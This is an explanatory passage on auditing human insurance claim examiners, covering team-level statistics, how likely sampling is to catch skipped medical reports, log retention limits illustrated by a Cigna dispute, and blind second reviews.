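How much information is lost by reporting only team totals depends on the statistic. If nine examiners average 12 minutes per file and the tenth averages one minute, the team's average is still almost 11 minutes. The share of reviews shorter than the minimum plausible time is more informative. If all ten handle the same number of files and the tenth examiner's reviews are always too short, that share is at least 10%. The auditor would know that something was wrong, but not whether one examiner skipped every file or all ten skipped a tenth of theirs.

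Sampling finds common failures easily but can miss rare ones. If reviewers fail to open the medical report in 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one such case. A sample of 150 raises this to about 95%. Sampling protects privacy best if the software records details only for the selected cases. However, if a patient later complains about a case outside the sample, those details will not exist.

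Short retention is a problem when errors take time to emerge. Nick van Terheyden won his dispute with Cigna seven months after his vitamin D test, when a log with a 31-day limit would already have been deleted. Before deleting the full click trace, an insurer can reduce this problem by calculating and saving a few results for each case, such as whether the examiner opened the medical report and her open-to-decision time. But it could not later recalculate active time with a different inactivity cutoff, or check whether a preview pane had shown her the report.

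An employer that doesn't use review times in disciplinary decisions can still act on errors found in blind second reviews, but these reviews take time to accumulate. If the employer repeats 2% of reviews and an examiner handles 40 files a day, it takes about two and a half weeks to collect ten second reviews of her work, and ten are too few to judge her fairly.
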